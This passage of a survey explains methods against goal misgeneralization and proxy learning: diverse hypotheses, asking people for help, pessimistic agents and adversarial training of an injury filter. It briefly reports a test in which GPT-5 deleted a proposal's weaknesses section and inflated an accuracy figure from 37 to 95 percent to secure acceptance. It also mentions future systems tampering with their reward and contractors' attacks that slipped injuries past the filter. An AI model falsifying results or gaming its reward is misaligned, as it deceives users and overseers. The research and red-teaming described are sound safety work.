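Here $\mathcal{L}(f_i)$ is the error of head $i$ on the labeled images. The last term penalizes the head if the proportions of its answers on the unlabeled images differ from the expected proportions $p(y)$, which keeps it from labeling them all as cows. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the strength of the added terms.

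The middle term, mutual information, measures how much one head's answer reveals about another's:

$$I(f_i, f_j) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b) \ln \frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

In this formula, $p(a,b)$ is the share of unlabeled images for which head $i$ predicts $a$ and head $j$ predicts $b$. Suppose two heads each predict "cow" for half of the images and "camel" for the other half, so that $p(a)\,p(b)$ is always 1/4. If the heads always agree, they both predict "cow" for half of the images and both predict "camel" for the rest, so the mutual information is $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \ln \tfrac{1/2}{1/4} = \ln 2$.

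| Relation between the heads | Both "cow" | Both "camel" | One of each | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always agree | 50% | 50% | 0% | ln 2 (0.69) |
| Agree 90 percent of the time | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.37 |
| Independent | 25% | 25% | 50% | 0 |
| Always differ | 0% | 0% | 100% | ln 2 (0.69) |

The loss trains the heads to be independent because they can disagree without using different features. If one head relies on the background, another could rely on it too and give the opposite answer on the unlabeled images, so neither would recognize the animal. The mutual information penalty is as high for this pair as for two identical heads. If each kind of animal is on grass in half of the unlabeled images and on sand in the rest, a head that relies on the animal and a head that relies on the background are independent, and the penalty is zero.

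When two heads disagree about whether an image shows a cow or a camel, exactly one of them is right, so every such label helps to decide between them. The uncertainty of a single model would be a poor guide to which images to label, because a model that has learned a spurious correlation can be confidently wrong, as *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) points out. Labeling images at random also works, but takes more labels. Lee and colleagues prove that

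$$m = \frac{2 \ln(2N/\delta)}{\Delta^2}$$

random labels are enough to pick the best of $N$ heads with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. For two heads with error rates of 10 and 60 percent, 36 labels give at least a 95 percent chance of choosing correctly. In one of their experiments, a single label from the top of the ranking was enough. A developer can also compare heat maps of the image regions each head relies on, which requires no new labels.

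### Where DivDis helped

The researchers removed the 240 Waterbirds training images whose background did not match the bird, so that a classifier using only the background would get every training image right. The unlabeled images came from the dataset's validation set, where the background does not predict the bird.

| Method | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.0 |
| Just Train Twice | 26.5 |
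| Group DRO | 47.1 |
| Two ordinary models combined | 34.8 |
| Two models trained to respond to different parts of the input | 33.4 |
| Two ordinary models, better one chosen with labels | 36.0 |
| DivDis | 82.4 |

Just Train Twice and group DRO had no counterexamples to emphasize, so their low scores were expected. Choosing between the two ordinary models with extra labels hardly helped, so DivDis's success depended on training the heads to differ. DivDis with 4 labels also did better than last-layer retraining with 128.

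DivDis also worked on Camelyon17, a large set of tissue images used to test tumor detection at a hospital that supplied no labeled images. It reached 90.4 percent accuracy, while five other methods that use unlabeled data reached 67.7 to 86.7 percent. The gain was much smaller for detecting collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest drain, so a classifier can learn to detect the drain instead of the disease. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the chance of ranking a sick patient above a healthy one from 71.7 to 73.7 percent.

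DivDis had its weakest result on the standard version of CelebA, where the labeled photographs include some blond men. Its worst-group accuracy was 55.0 percent, compared with 81.1 percent for Just Train Twice. When the researchers chose settings by average accuracy, without group labels, Just Train Twice fell to 40.6 percent and DivDis stayed at 55.0. A developer who has both counterexamples and group labels should therefore probably try a reweighting method such as Just Train Twice first.

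### D-BAT

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. It trains separate models one after another instead of several heads at once. The first model trains normally. The next one fits the same labeled data, with a penalty for agreeing with the first on each unlabeled example:

$$A = -\ln\big(p_1(0)\,p_2(1) + p_1(1)\,p_2(0)\big)$$

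Here $p_1(0)$ is the probability the first model gives to answer 0, and so on. If both models give answer 1 a probability of 0.9, the penalty is $-\ln 0.18$, or 1.71. If the new model instead gives answer 1 a probability of 0.1, the penalty is $-\ln 0.82$, or 0.20. The penalty is lowest when the models always differ, whereas DivDis trains models to make independent predictions.

The researchers tested D-BAT on images that paired a handwritten digit with a picture of clothing or a vehicle. In training, the digit and the picture always indicated the same answer. In testing, only the picture did. They also varied where the unlabeled images came from:

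| Task | Ordinary training (%) | D-BAT, unlabeled images like the test images (%) | D-BAT, other unlabeled images (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coat or dress | 52.9 | 94.8 | 89.0 |
| Car or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 | 58.0 |
| Tumor or healthy tissue | 80.3 | 93.1 | 88.8 |

The other images for the vehicle task showed things like frogs and cats, and those for the tumor task came from a different hospital. D-BAT still helped with these, but generally less. Pagliardini and colleagues warn that badly chosen unlabeled data can introduce a new shortcut. If the unlabeled images are easy to tell apart from the labeled ones, the new model can keep using the digit and reverse its answers on the unlabeled images.

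### How much depends on the unlabeled data and the model

In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) tested both methods under less favorable conditions. They assumed that someone would always choose the best hypothesis, so the failures they found come from training the hypotheses rather than from choosing between them.

The most important property of the unlabeled data is how often the proxy gives the right answer on it. D-BAT looks for a rule that always disagrees with the first model. If the first model has learned the proxy, the intended rule does this only when the proxy is always wrong. DivDis looks for a rule that disagrees about half the time, so it works best when the proxy is right half the time. On images pairing a digit with a vehicle, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points as the unlabeled data moved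 away from each method's ideal. Tuning the strength of the penalty did not make up for this.

The effect was milder on a version of CelebA in which gender always predicted hair color in the labeled photographs. Average accuracy was as follows, with DivDis changed to train one hypothesis at a time:

| Unlabeled photographs where gender gives the right answer | D-BAT (%) | DivDis (%) |
|---|---|---|
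| None | 84.6 | 84.8 |
| Half | 82.8 | 86.1 |
| All | 74.6 | 73.2 |

The Waterbirds validation set is close to ideal for DivDis, since the background is right half the time for each kind of bird. Unlabeled data from real use may be much less helpful, because a proxy that worked throughout training will often keep working in most new situations. If the proxy is right 90 percent of the time, it and the intended rule have a mutual information of 0.37, and DivDis penalizes the pair of heads the developer wants. Benoit and colleagues suggest mixing the two methods' penalties according to an estimate of how often the proxy is right, but that estimate would probably require some labels.

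The choice of network and pretraining also affects accuracy. On fully correlated Waterbirds and a dataset of household objects, replacing the best pretrained model with the next best lowered accuracy by up to 20 points. No model was best on both datasets, and accuracy on a standard image benchmark did not predict which would do well. In one comparison on Waterbirds, DivDis had a worst-group accuracy of 81.3 percent with pretraining and 28.9 percent without it. With D-BAT, changing the unlabeled data could reverse which of two networks did better.

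The researchers explain this with a proof that disagreement alone guarantees very little. Suppose there are two unlabeled images, both of waterbirds, and three hypotheses that fit the labeled data:

| Hypothesis | Image 1 | Image 2 | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Waterbird | Landbird | 1 of 2 |
| B | Landbird | Waterbird | 1 of 2 |
| C | Landbird | Landbird | 0 of 2 |

Any two of these hypotheses agree on at most one image, so they are diverse, but none does better than guessing. There can be $2n-1$ such hypotheses for $n$ images. DivDis and D-BAT avoid such arbitrary rules only because the network's inductive bias favors some ways of disagreeing over others. If the network does not readily learn the intended rule, training it to disagree is unlikely to produce that rule.

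Adding hypotheses did not solve the problem. On fully correlated Waterbirds, D-BAT's accuracy was 57.1 percent with any number of hypotheses from two to five, and DivDis's stayed between 48.4 and 51.7 percent. These runs used each method's second-best pretrained model, to test whether more hypotheses would close the gap. DivDis did worse with 64 heads.

More heads may still help when there are several proxies. Lee, Yao and Finn tested DivDis on images made of four pictures, each of which was enough to predict the label. Going from two heads to four raised the best accuracy for recognizing house numbers from 66.5 to 75.1 percent. But on cars and trucks, the hardest of the four, the best head reached only 53.4 percent, and guessing gives 50. If the intended goal is the hardest to learn, it may be missing from the hypotheses.

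*Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) compares strategies for keeping several hypotheses different while a trained model adapts to unlabeled test data. A strategy based on gradients consistently did best, including on the Waterbirds dataset.

### Two reward hypotheses in CoinRun

An agent's goal is harder to correct than a classifier's answer, because the agent also has to learn how to reach that goal. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) addressed this by forming several hypotheses about the reward, then training the agent on one of them.

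Their approach comes from Stuart Armstrong's idea of concept extrapolation, which means extending a concept to situations where features that used to go together come apart. In an interview with the podcast AXRP, AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he gives the example of images with one zero above another, or one 1 above another. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but every curve of every digit also predicts the label. There are therefore hundreds of possible hypotheses. If the unlabeled images show a zero above a 1, the top and bottom digits become the hypotheses worth separating. If they mix the left half of one digit with the right half of another, different hypotheses matter. (Armstrong's group has also published a benchmark for this problem, which belongs with testing.)

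The CoinRun agent used an algorithm called ACE. It first trained on ordinary levels and then went through these steps:

1. The agent explored 50 levels with the coin at a random place, moving mostly right. It received no reward and recorded the first 50 time steps of each level.
2. ACE compared these recordings with rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two possible reward functions. One corresponded to reaching the right end, the other to getting the coin.
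3. A person saw one high-scoring image for each reward function and chose the one that showed the intended goal.
4. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with the coin moved, using the chosen function as its reward.

The researchers also trained a "prudent" agent, which skipped the person's choice and maximized the average of the two reward functions. They tested the standard agent and both ACE agents on 50,000 new levels, and compared them with a simple program that always moved or jumped right:

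| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin (%) |
|---|---|
| Always goes right | 55.50 |
| Standard agent | 59.13 |
| Prudent ACE agent | 65.42 |
| ACE agent after the person's choice | 71.70 |

The standard agent did only 3.63 points better than the program, perhaps just because it avoids monsters and lava. The ACE agent did 16.20 points better. In one level where both agents jumped past the coin, the ACE agent went back for it, while the standard agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

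This is direct evidence that training several hypotheses can help with goal misgeneralization, but it is hard to build on. ACE is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues do not explain how it turns the recordings into two reward functions. ACE also used unlabeled levels of the same kind as the test levels, which required someone to have already thought of moving the coin. The ACE agent still failed to get the coin in more than a quarter of the levels, and the scores do not separate levels where it died on the way from levels where it pursued something else.

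Averaging the rewards worked fairly well because an agent in CoinRun can often get the coin on its way to the right end. When two possible goals conflict, maximizing their average can mean sacrificing the intended one. (Acting cautiously in such cases is a separate method.)

### Reward models for language models

Two of the DivDis researchers later applied the idea to reward models. In *Inference-Time Alignment via Hypothesis Reweighting*, Lee, Williams and colleagues (2024) added 100 heads to a pretrained reward model with 2 billion parameters, increasing its size by only 0.03 percent. Their method, HyRe, keeps the heads different by adding the output of a fixed random network to each, rather than by penalizing agreement.

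HyRe also keeps all the heads instead of choosing one. A person first compares a few pairs of answers from the kind of task the model will face. If head $k$ gets $L_k$ of these comparisons wrong, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{e^{-L_k}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

With three heads that make 0, 1 and 3 mistakes, the weights are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The model's score for a new answer is the weighted average of the heads' scores, so no further training is necessary.

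On RewardBench, a collection of tests for reward models, accuracy depended on the number of comparisons available for each test:

| Reward model | Original (%) | Equal weights (%) | 1 comparison (%) | 5 comparisons (%) | 10 comparisons (%) | Best possible weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters | 88.4 | 87.1 | 86.5 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 93.1 |
| 8 billion parameters | 94.0 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 94.7 | 95.0 | 97.2 |

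The gains over the original models are small, but the last column shows that the heads contained better combinations than ten comparisons could identify.

HyRe can only choose among rules its heads have learned. It did no better than equal weights on four datasets with other kinds of distribution shift, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The researchers suspect that none of the heads had learned the right behavior. Similarly, if the better answer in the training data is always the longer one, all 100 heads may learn length as a proxy for quality, and no set of weights would correct that. DivDis, by contrast, trains its heads to differ on unlabeled examples, which could include short, accurate answers.

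In more recent work on robots, people give additional information while the reward model is still learning. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), people give reasons for some of their preferences. A reason can rule out a hypothesis that fits every comparison, because it names the feature that mattered. On a picking task under changed conditions, a model trained with reasons for a quarter of its comparisons was 78.3 percent accurate, compared with 54.0 percent for a standard model trained without reasons. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people instead answer questions about the features whose importance the demonstrations left unclear. This recovered the true reward faster than standard questions did, but an earlier diagnosis has to supply the list of features, and any errors in the list carry over into what the robot learns.

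## Asking people about unfamiliar cases and acting cautiously

When an algorithm has produced two hypotheses about the goal, one well-chosen question can settle which is right. An agent that has learned only one goal needs another way to choose what to ask. Before deployment, it can ask people about situations it has not yet encountered. During deployment, it can ask when something looks unfamiliar and act cautiously until somebody answers.

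### Rating imagined behavior

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, have people rate behavior that an algorithm makes up. Their method, ReQueST, works as follows:

1. Record behavior in the environment, and train a generative model on it that predicts starting states and the result of each action.
2. Use the generative model to compose a trajectory, a short sequence of states and actions, that would be informative to ask about.
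3. Ask a person to label each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
4. Train several networks to predict these labels. Repeat from step 2 until the person is satisfied with the predictions.
5. Deploy an agent that plans with the generative model and the learned reward.

In step 2, the algorithm searches for the trajectory $\tau$ that maximizes

$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where $p(\tau)$ is the trajectory's probability under the generative model, and $\lambda$ sets how realistic it has to be. $J$ takes four forms in turn. The first is how much the networks disagree, which resembles the disagreement between heads in DivDis. The others are high predicted reward, low predicted reward, and difference from the trajectories people have already labeled.

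High predicted reward is probably the most useful of these criteria against a proxy goal. Suppose all the networks have learned to reward being at the right end of a CoinRun level. Their predictions match, so looking for disagreement would not expose the error. But a trajectory with the highest predicted reward might end at the right-hand wall with the coin left behind, and a person would not label that as good. This works only if the generative model can produce a level with the coin elsewhere. If the model learned from ordinary levels, such a level has a very low probability, and a large $\lambda$ rules it out.

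Reddy and colleagues tested ReQueST with simulated users. In one task, the agent started in the corner near its goal during training and in the opposite corner, near a trap, during testing. ReQueST learned to recognize every unsafe state, and its agent never entered the trap, while agents trained on ratings of real behavior in the training environment failed 75 percent of the time. But the researchers had designed this task to favor unrealistic trajectories. In a car-racing game, ReQueST did best when every trajectory had to be possible under the generative model.

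*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) then used real people. The agent had to collect three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the generative model, and 10 hours rating generated video clips by drawing a curve of the reward over time. The agent collected two apples on average. An agent trained by ordinary reinforcement learning collected all three, but even in the best case it fell off more than 900 times while learning. Overall, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer falls, and the only falls during training were the contractors' mistakes. When people gave simple labels instead of curves, the agent collected barely one apple.

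### Feedback from a language model

A language model can both suggest unfamiliar cases and judge them. *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization* (2024) tries this in the maze where agents learn to go to the upper right corner instead of the cheese. Nait El Barj and Sautory trained an agent for 50 million steps, then showed GPT-4 Turbo 300 of its paths and asked how the goal might fail to generalize. In 80 percent of queries, GPT-4 Turbo pointed out that the cheese could not be told apart from its location.

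The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese in random places, and GPT-4 compared 1,800 pairs of the resulting paths. Because GPT-4 favored whichever path came second, they asked about each pair in both orders. They trained a reward model on the answers and used it to train the agent for another 25 million steps in the original mazes.

They repeated this with training regions of ten sizes, placing the cheese at random within the region. The agent reached the cheese in new places more often than an ordinary agent did for seven of the ten sizes, with the largest gain at size 4. It did no better at size 1, where the cheese was always in the corner. The reward model may well have penalized going to an empty corner, but the agent never saw an empty corner in the original mazes. Using the learned reward in the new mazes would probably have helped more, as it did for the ACE agent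 in CoinRun.

GPT-4 was right 77 percent of the time when judging whether a path through a maze reached the cheese, though it could solve only 10 percent of mazes itself. This suggests that a supervisor can be useful without being able to do the task. But half of the paths in that test reached the cheese, so guessing would have been right 50 percent of the time.

### Choosing comparisons for people to judge

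Developers of language models usually collect human feedback as comparisons between two answers. In active preference collection, an algorithm chooses which comparisons to ask about. *CoAct* (2026) describes two common measures for making this choice: how unpredictable the model's answers to a prompt are, and the gap between the predicted rewards of two answers, $|\hat r(x,y_1) - \hat r(x,y_2)|$. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favors pairs with a small gap because near-ties are the most ambiguous.

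Asking people to compare answers that a reward model scores almost equally can fail to reveal that the model has learned a proxy. For example, a model that has learned to reward length may give a long wrong answer a score of 3 and a short correct one a score of 1. A person's judgment of this pair would expose the error, but the gap of 2 makes it look like a pair the model already scores correctly.

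Active selection also does not consistently beat random selection. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that active selection produced significantly better reward models and fine-tuned models than fixed rules for choosing pairs. The title of *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) suggests the opposite for modern language models, whose own answers may already be varied enough. In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), none of the algorithms did better with active selection than with random selection when crowd workers supplied the labels. This was probably because the workers wanted different things, so asking them about the most uncertain cases did not settle those cases.

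Choosing which comparisons to ask about shifts the data distribution, which can expose errors that ordinary checks miss. *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges* (2026) shows this for language models that stand in for human judges. Suppose a judge overestimates people's preference for the first answer by 20 percentage points on technical questions and underestimates it by 20 points on everyday questions, which are equally common. These errors average to zero across all questions, but they no longer cancel out if the algorithm asks mostly about technical ones.

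*Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes how a robot can find features that a person's demonstrations left unclear. The robot looks for features that vary widely across the demonstrations, such as the distance between a cup and a laptop. Wide variation might mean that the person doesn't care about the feature, or that they do care but the demonstrations happened not to show it. The robot tells the person which features it is unsure about, and their response shows which explanation is right.

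### When asking is worth the cost

All of these methods need access to the unfamiliar cases, or a good imitation of them, before deployment. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that if no available training level distinguishes between the goals, a developer needs other assumptions, and they mention agents that ask for help as one option.

Suppose an agent finds a coin halfway through a level and considers two goals, getting the coin and reaching the end. It gives the likelier goal a probability of $p$. Pursuing the wrong goal loses $L$, and asking costs $c$. If the person is always right, asking pays when

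$$(1-p)\,L > c$$

With $c = 1$ and $L = 20$, the agent should ask unless it is at least 95 percent sure. If the person answers wrongly with probability $e$ and the agent follows the answer, the cost of asking rises to $c + eL$:

| Probability of the likelier goal | Expected loss from acting | Cost of asking, person always right | Cost of asking, person wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 3 |
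| 90% | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 99% | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |

An agent that is 90 percent confident should ask a reliable person but not an unreliable one. A third option, such as stopping, is best if its expected loss is lower than that of both acting and asking. When a mistake is irreversible, $L$ is large, so even a nearly certain agent should ask. With $L = 1{,}000$ and a reliable person, the agent should ask whenever its confidence is below 99.9 percent.

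The rule depends on $p$ being accurate. If training has left the agent 99.9 percent sure that the goal is to reach the end, it does not ask, because it estimates a loss of only 0.02 from running past the coin when the actual loss is 20.

### Asking too late in CoinRun

*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) studies a CoinRun agent that could ask for help. The agent had trained with the coin at the right end of each level. Whenever it asked for help, a mentor chose its next action. The mentor was a second agent that had trained with the coin in random places. The researchers tested the pair on 1,000 levels with the coin moved.

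Five of the triggers measured how uncertain the agent was about its next action. With one of them, the agent asked when the probability of its most likely action fell below a threshold. The researchers set the threshold at a percentile of the values seen in training. The 20th percentile led to requests in about 20 percent of time steps, so they could compare triggers at the same rate of asking. They did not penalize requests.

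All five triggers helped the agent get the coin more often, even when requests were rare, and none was significantly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked after reaching the right-hand wall, when it had already passed the coin, and rarely when the coin came into view. An agent that has learned to run right has no reason to be unsure of its next move when it sees the coin.

Trinh and colleagues then tried an anomaly detector called Deep SVDD. It learns to map training observations close to a central point, and the agent asks for help when a new observation lands far from that point. The detector barely outperformed the first five triggers when applied to the raw image, perhaps because the coin fills few pixels. It did better on the agent's internal features, but the requests had no clear connection to the coin.

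Asking for help at random times worked about as well as the best detector and significantly better than the uncertainty-based triggers. Random requests don't depend on the agent's confidence, so some come early enough for the mentor to steer the agent to the coin.

To find out how much better an agent could do, the researchers trained two policies directly on the test levels to decide when to ask. Both did far better than every other method, though this training would not be possible in practice. The policy that received the image asked 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was visible and never when it was not. The one that received the agent's internal features asked 6.1 percent of the time with the coin visible and 13.4 percent without it, and tended to ask near ledges, where coins often were. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features do not represent the coin at all. The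 evidence is indirect, since ledges may have been easier for the second policy to learn, but the conclusion would explain why triggers based on those features did not respond to the coin.

### Learning when to hand over control

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to 19 environments in a benchmark called YRC-Bench. At each step, a novice agent either acts or hands control to an expert, and the novice can take control back later. The novice never interacts with the expert during training. The score includes a penalty for each step under the expert's control and is averaged over a range of penalty sizes.

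Without the expert, a developer cannot directly test when the novice should ask for help. The researchers therefore simulate the situation in the training environments, using a weaker copy of the novice, trained on fewer tasks, as the novice and the real novice as the expert. The developer picks the threshold for asking that works best in this simulation. Methods tuned this way performed best in 14 of the 19 environments.

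No method performed best in more than three environments, and asking at random was again among the strongest. In 10 environments, a policy trained with access to the test conditions did much better than the best practical method, so thresholds on a single measure of confidence seem too simple. Policies given the raw observations outperformed those given only the novice's features or action probabilities in 15 environments, which agrees with the CoinRun result.

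Simple measures of the novice's confidence beat Deep SVDD in 10 environments, whereas Deep SVDD on internal features had done better when the coin moved. The kind of shift may explain this, since YRC-Bench's test levels for CoinRun are harder but keep the coin at the right end. An agent is often unsure when it lacks a skill, but it may be confident when it skillfully pursues a proxy goal.

Language-model agents can ask in words about an unclear instruction, but they do not always do so. *Just Do It!?* (2025) describes a test in which GPT-5 had to make sure a research proposal would be accepted. It deleted the section on weaknesses and changed a reported accuracy from 37 to 95 percent instead of improving the writing or asking what the user meant.

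### Planning for the worst case

An agent that considers several possible goals can be cautious without asking people. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) treats a designer's written reward as evidence of what the designer wants, reliable only in the environments the designer had in mind. In its example, a robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training environment has no lava, so the written reward gives no information about it. As *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) explains, inverse reward design computes how likely each possible reward function is to be the intended one, then looks for a policy that avoids uncertain outcomes.

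Suppose crossing lava could be worth −10, 0 or +10 points, all equally likely, and a shortcut across it saves 2 points. An agent that maximizes the average takes the shortcut because it gains 2 points on average, and the prudent agent of Armstrong and colleagues would do the same. A risk-averse robot goes around because the shortcut loses 8 points in the worst case. In the experiments, risk-averse robots avoided lava even when the designer gave them only raw observations and no lava detector.

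*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) applies the same idea to an agent that is uncertain about its whole environment. The agent assigns a probability to each of many world-models, which predict the observations and rewards that follow its actions. It selects the most probable models until their total probability exceeds a threshold $\beta$, then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case return across those models.

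For example, three world-models have probabilities of 70, 26 and 4 percent. A bold plan earns 0.9 in the first two and nothing in the third, while a cautious plan earns 0.5 in all three. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent considers only the first two and chooses the bold plan. With $\beta = 0.97$, it also considers the third and chooses the cautious one.

The agent can also let a mentor act. It does so if every plan has a worst case of zero, or if its current beliefs suggest that the mentor might earn much more. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much as the mentor and that its chance of asking falls to zero. They also prove a bound on any event $E$ that has never happened, provided its occurrence is not too hard to compute. The probability that the agent never causes $E$ for the first time is at least

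$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

Here $w_E$ is the initial probability of a world-model that matches reality until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until $E$ happens, no observation can favor the true world-model over this one. If $\beta$ is high enough, the agent keeps considering this world-model, and any plan that causes $E$ has a worst case of zero. If $w_E$ is 0.001, then $\beta = 0.95$ guarantees nothing, while $\beta = 0.99999$ gives a probability of at least 99 percent.

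In principle, this agent would avoid the CoinRun agent's mistake, because it would keep both "the coin gives the reward" and "the right end gives the reward" among its world-models. But the theory assumes that the true environment is among the world-models, and the calculation is intractable unless the world-models are very few or very simple. The bound also covers harmless events, so a very pessimistic agent leaves almost everything new to its mentor.

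### Guarantees for an agent that asks

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, avoid reasoning over world-models. They assume instead that advice for one situation remains nearly as safe in a similar one. Let $m(x)$ be the mentor's action in situation $x$, and $\mu(x,a)$ the chance that action $a$ avoids catastrophe there. For any other situation $x'$,

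$$|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

where $L$ is now a constant that limits how fast advice loses its value with distance.

This assumption is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent whose rate of asking falls to zero is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even with a perfect mentor. They get a positive result by also assuming that the mentor follows a policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. Their algorithm mostly follows policies that have agreed with the mentor so far, and sometimes asks at random. It also asks before taking any action that the mentor has never chosen in a sufficiently similar situation.

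Over $T$ steps, the agent's chance of catastrophe exceeds the mentor's by an amount that shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions that describe a situation. The number of questions grows roughly as $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. For a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Dimensions | Extra chance of catastrophe | Share of steps with a question |
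|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |

The omitted constants could change these numbers a lot, but the guarantee clearly weakens fast as situations get more complex. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and its rate of asking falls to zero, even if some errors are permanent and it never sees the same state twice.

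Both results need a measure of distance that reflects the differences that would change the mentor's action. In CoinRun, moving the coin changes only a few pixels, so two images can be very close even though the mentor would act differently. If the agent measures distance with its own features, and these leave out the coin, the two situations may look identical, in which case the agent will follow old advice without asking.

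### Whether people can answer

The amount of human time available limits all of these methods. Rahtz and colleagues needed 170 hours for one small arena, and a new task may require experts instead of crowd workers. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* gives the example of medical assistance, where each comparison may take specialist knowledge and careful judgment. Letting the supervisor decide when to intervene doesn't easily solve this, because people find it hard to tell exactly when an AI agent needs help, as Danesh and colleagues point out.

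Unfamiliar cases are also the ones people are most likely to misjudge. ReQueST assumes that people can recognize an unsafe state. Rahtz and colleagues consider this reasonable for current tasks, but warn that future systems may tamper with their reward in ways people cannot recognize. The mentor experiments avoid this problem by using trained agents or programmed experts that can already do the task.

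In an unfamiliar and dangerous case, it may be safer for the agent to ask a person what they would do than to ask them to approve its plan. Cohen and Hutter observe that a mentor might not recognize that a complicated sequence of actions leads to disaster, but would be very unlikely to carry it out themselves.

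## Adversarial training on inputs

An agent can ask for help only if it notices that something is unfamiliar, and the CoinRun agent usually noticed too late. In adversarial training, a person or program instead searches for inputs on which a trained model misbehaves, and the developer trains the model on whatever the search finds. The process is a loop:

1. Search for inputs that make the current model misbehave.
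2. Label each one with the right behavior.
3. Train the model on them, together with ordinary examples so that it keeps its other skills.
4. Search again, this time attacking the updated model.

### Small changes and unrestricted search

Most adversarial training of image classifiers searches only among small changes to known images. The objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \ell(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y)\Big]$$

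Here $x$ is an image with the right answer $y$, $\delta$ is a change to the image, and $\epsilon$ limits the size of the change. The inner part finds the change that raises the error $\ell$ the most, and training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to lower that error. The change is too small to affect what the image shows, so $y$ stays correct and nobody has to relabel the image.

Such a narrow search would not reveal the proxy goal in CoinRun. Suppose each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1, and $\epsilon$ lets each one change by 0.03. The search can add faint noise, but it can't remove the coin from beside the wall and draw it on a ledge. If it could, the right moves would be different and the old label would be wrong. Finding a distinguishing situation takes an unrestricted search:

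$$\min_\theta \; \max_{x \in X} \; \ell\big(f_\theta(x),\, y(x)\big)$$

$X$ now contains every input the model might receive, and $y(x)$ is the right behavior for input $x$. (Minimax regret training applies a similar idea to game levels.) No search can cover all of $X$, and a person or a reliable program has to label each new input.

### A filter for injuries in stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) tried an unrestricted search on a simple task. Given three sentences of fan fiction, a language model suggested the next sentence, which was not allowed to introduce an injury to any character. A classifier with 304 million parameters estimated the chance that each suggestion introduced an injury, and the system discarded suggestions that scored above a threshold. The classifier failed when it let through a suggestion that introduced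 an injury.

The researchers first trained the classifier on 166,210 labeled excerpts, then added examples from three kinds of attack. Contractors wrote the first set by hand, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce the second. For the third, contractors rewrote excerpts with a tool that highlighted influential words and suggested replacements. The average time a contractor needed to find a failure was as follows:

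| Classifier | Without the tool (minutes) | With the tool (minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 20 | 13 |
| After adversarial training | 44 | 26 |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the time, but at 26 minutes per failure, one person could still find about 18 in an eight-hour day.

Adversarial training did not reduce ordinary performance. Among 100,033 new excerpts, 2,447 contained injuries, and the classifier missed two of these before adversarial training and two after. The researchers set the threshold so strictly that the filter also rejected about a quarter of harmless excerpts. Even so, raters judged the filtered stories about as good as unfiltered ones, preferring them 49.4 percent of the time.

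Four months later, lead author Daniel Ziegler wrote in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (posted as dmz, 2022) that the team's original blog post had been too positive. Adversarial training had not reduced the failure rate on randomly chosen stories, although the classifier had missed only two beforehand, so the test could show little improvement. More seriously, a team member using the tool took about 40 minutes to find a sentence describing a graphic death that the classifier gave a 0.10 percent chance of containing an injury.

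According to the post, several of the team's choices were to blame. The team told contractors to push the score as low as possible, so they mostly wrote ambiguous cases, and the training data included few blatant injuries. The team updated the classifier only once during the tool-assisted attacks, so contractors could reuse tactics that had already worked. The classifier was also too small to learn much from the new examples.

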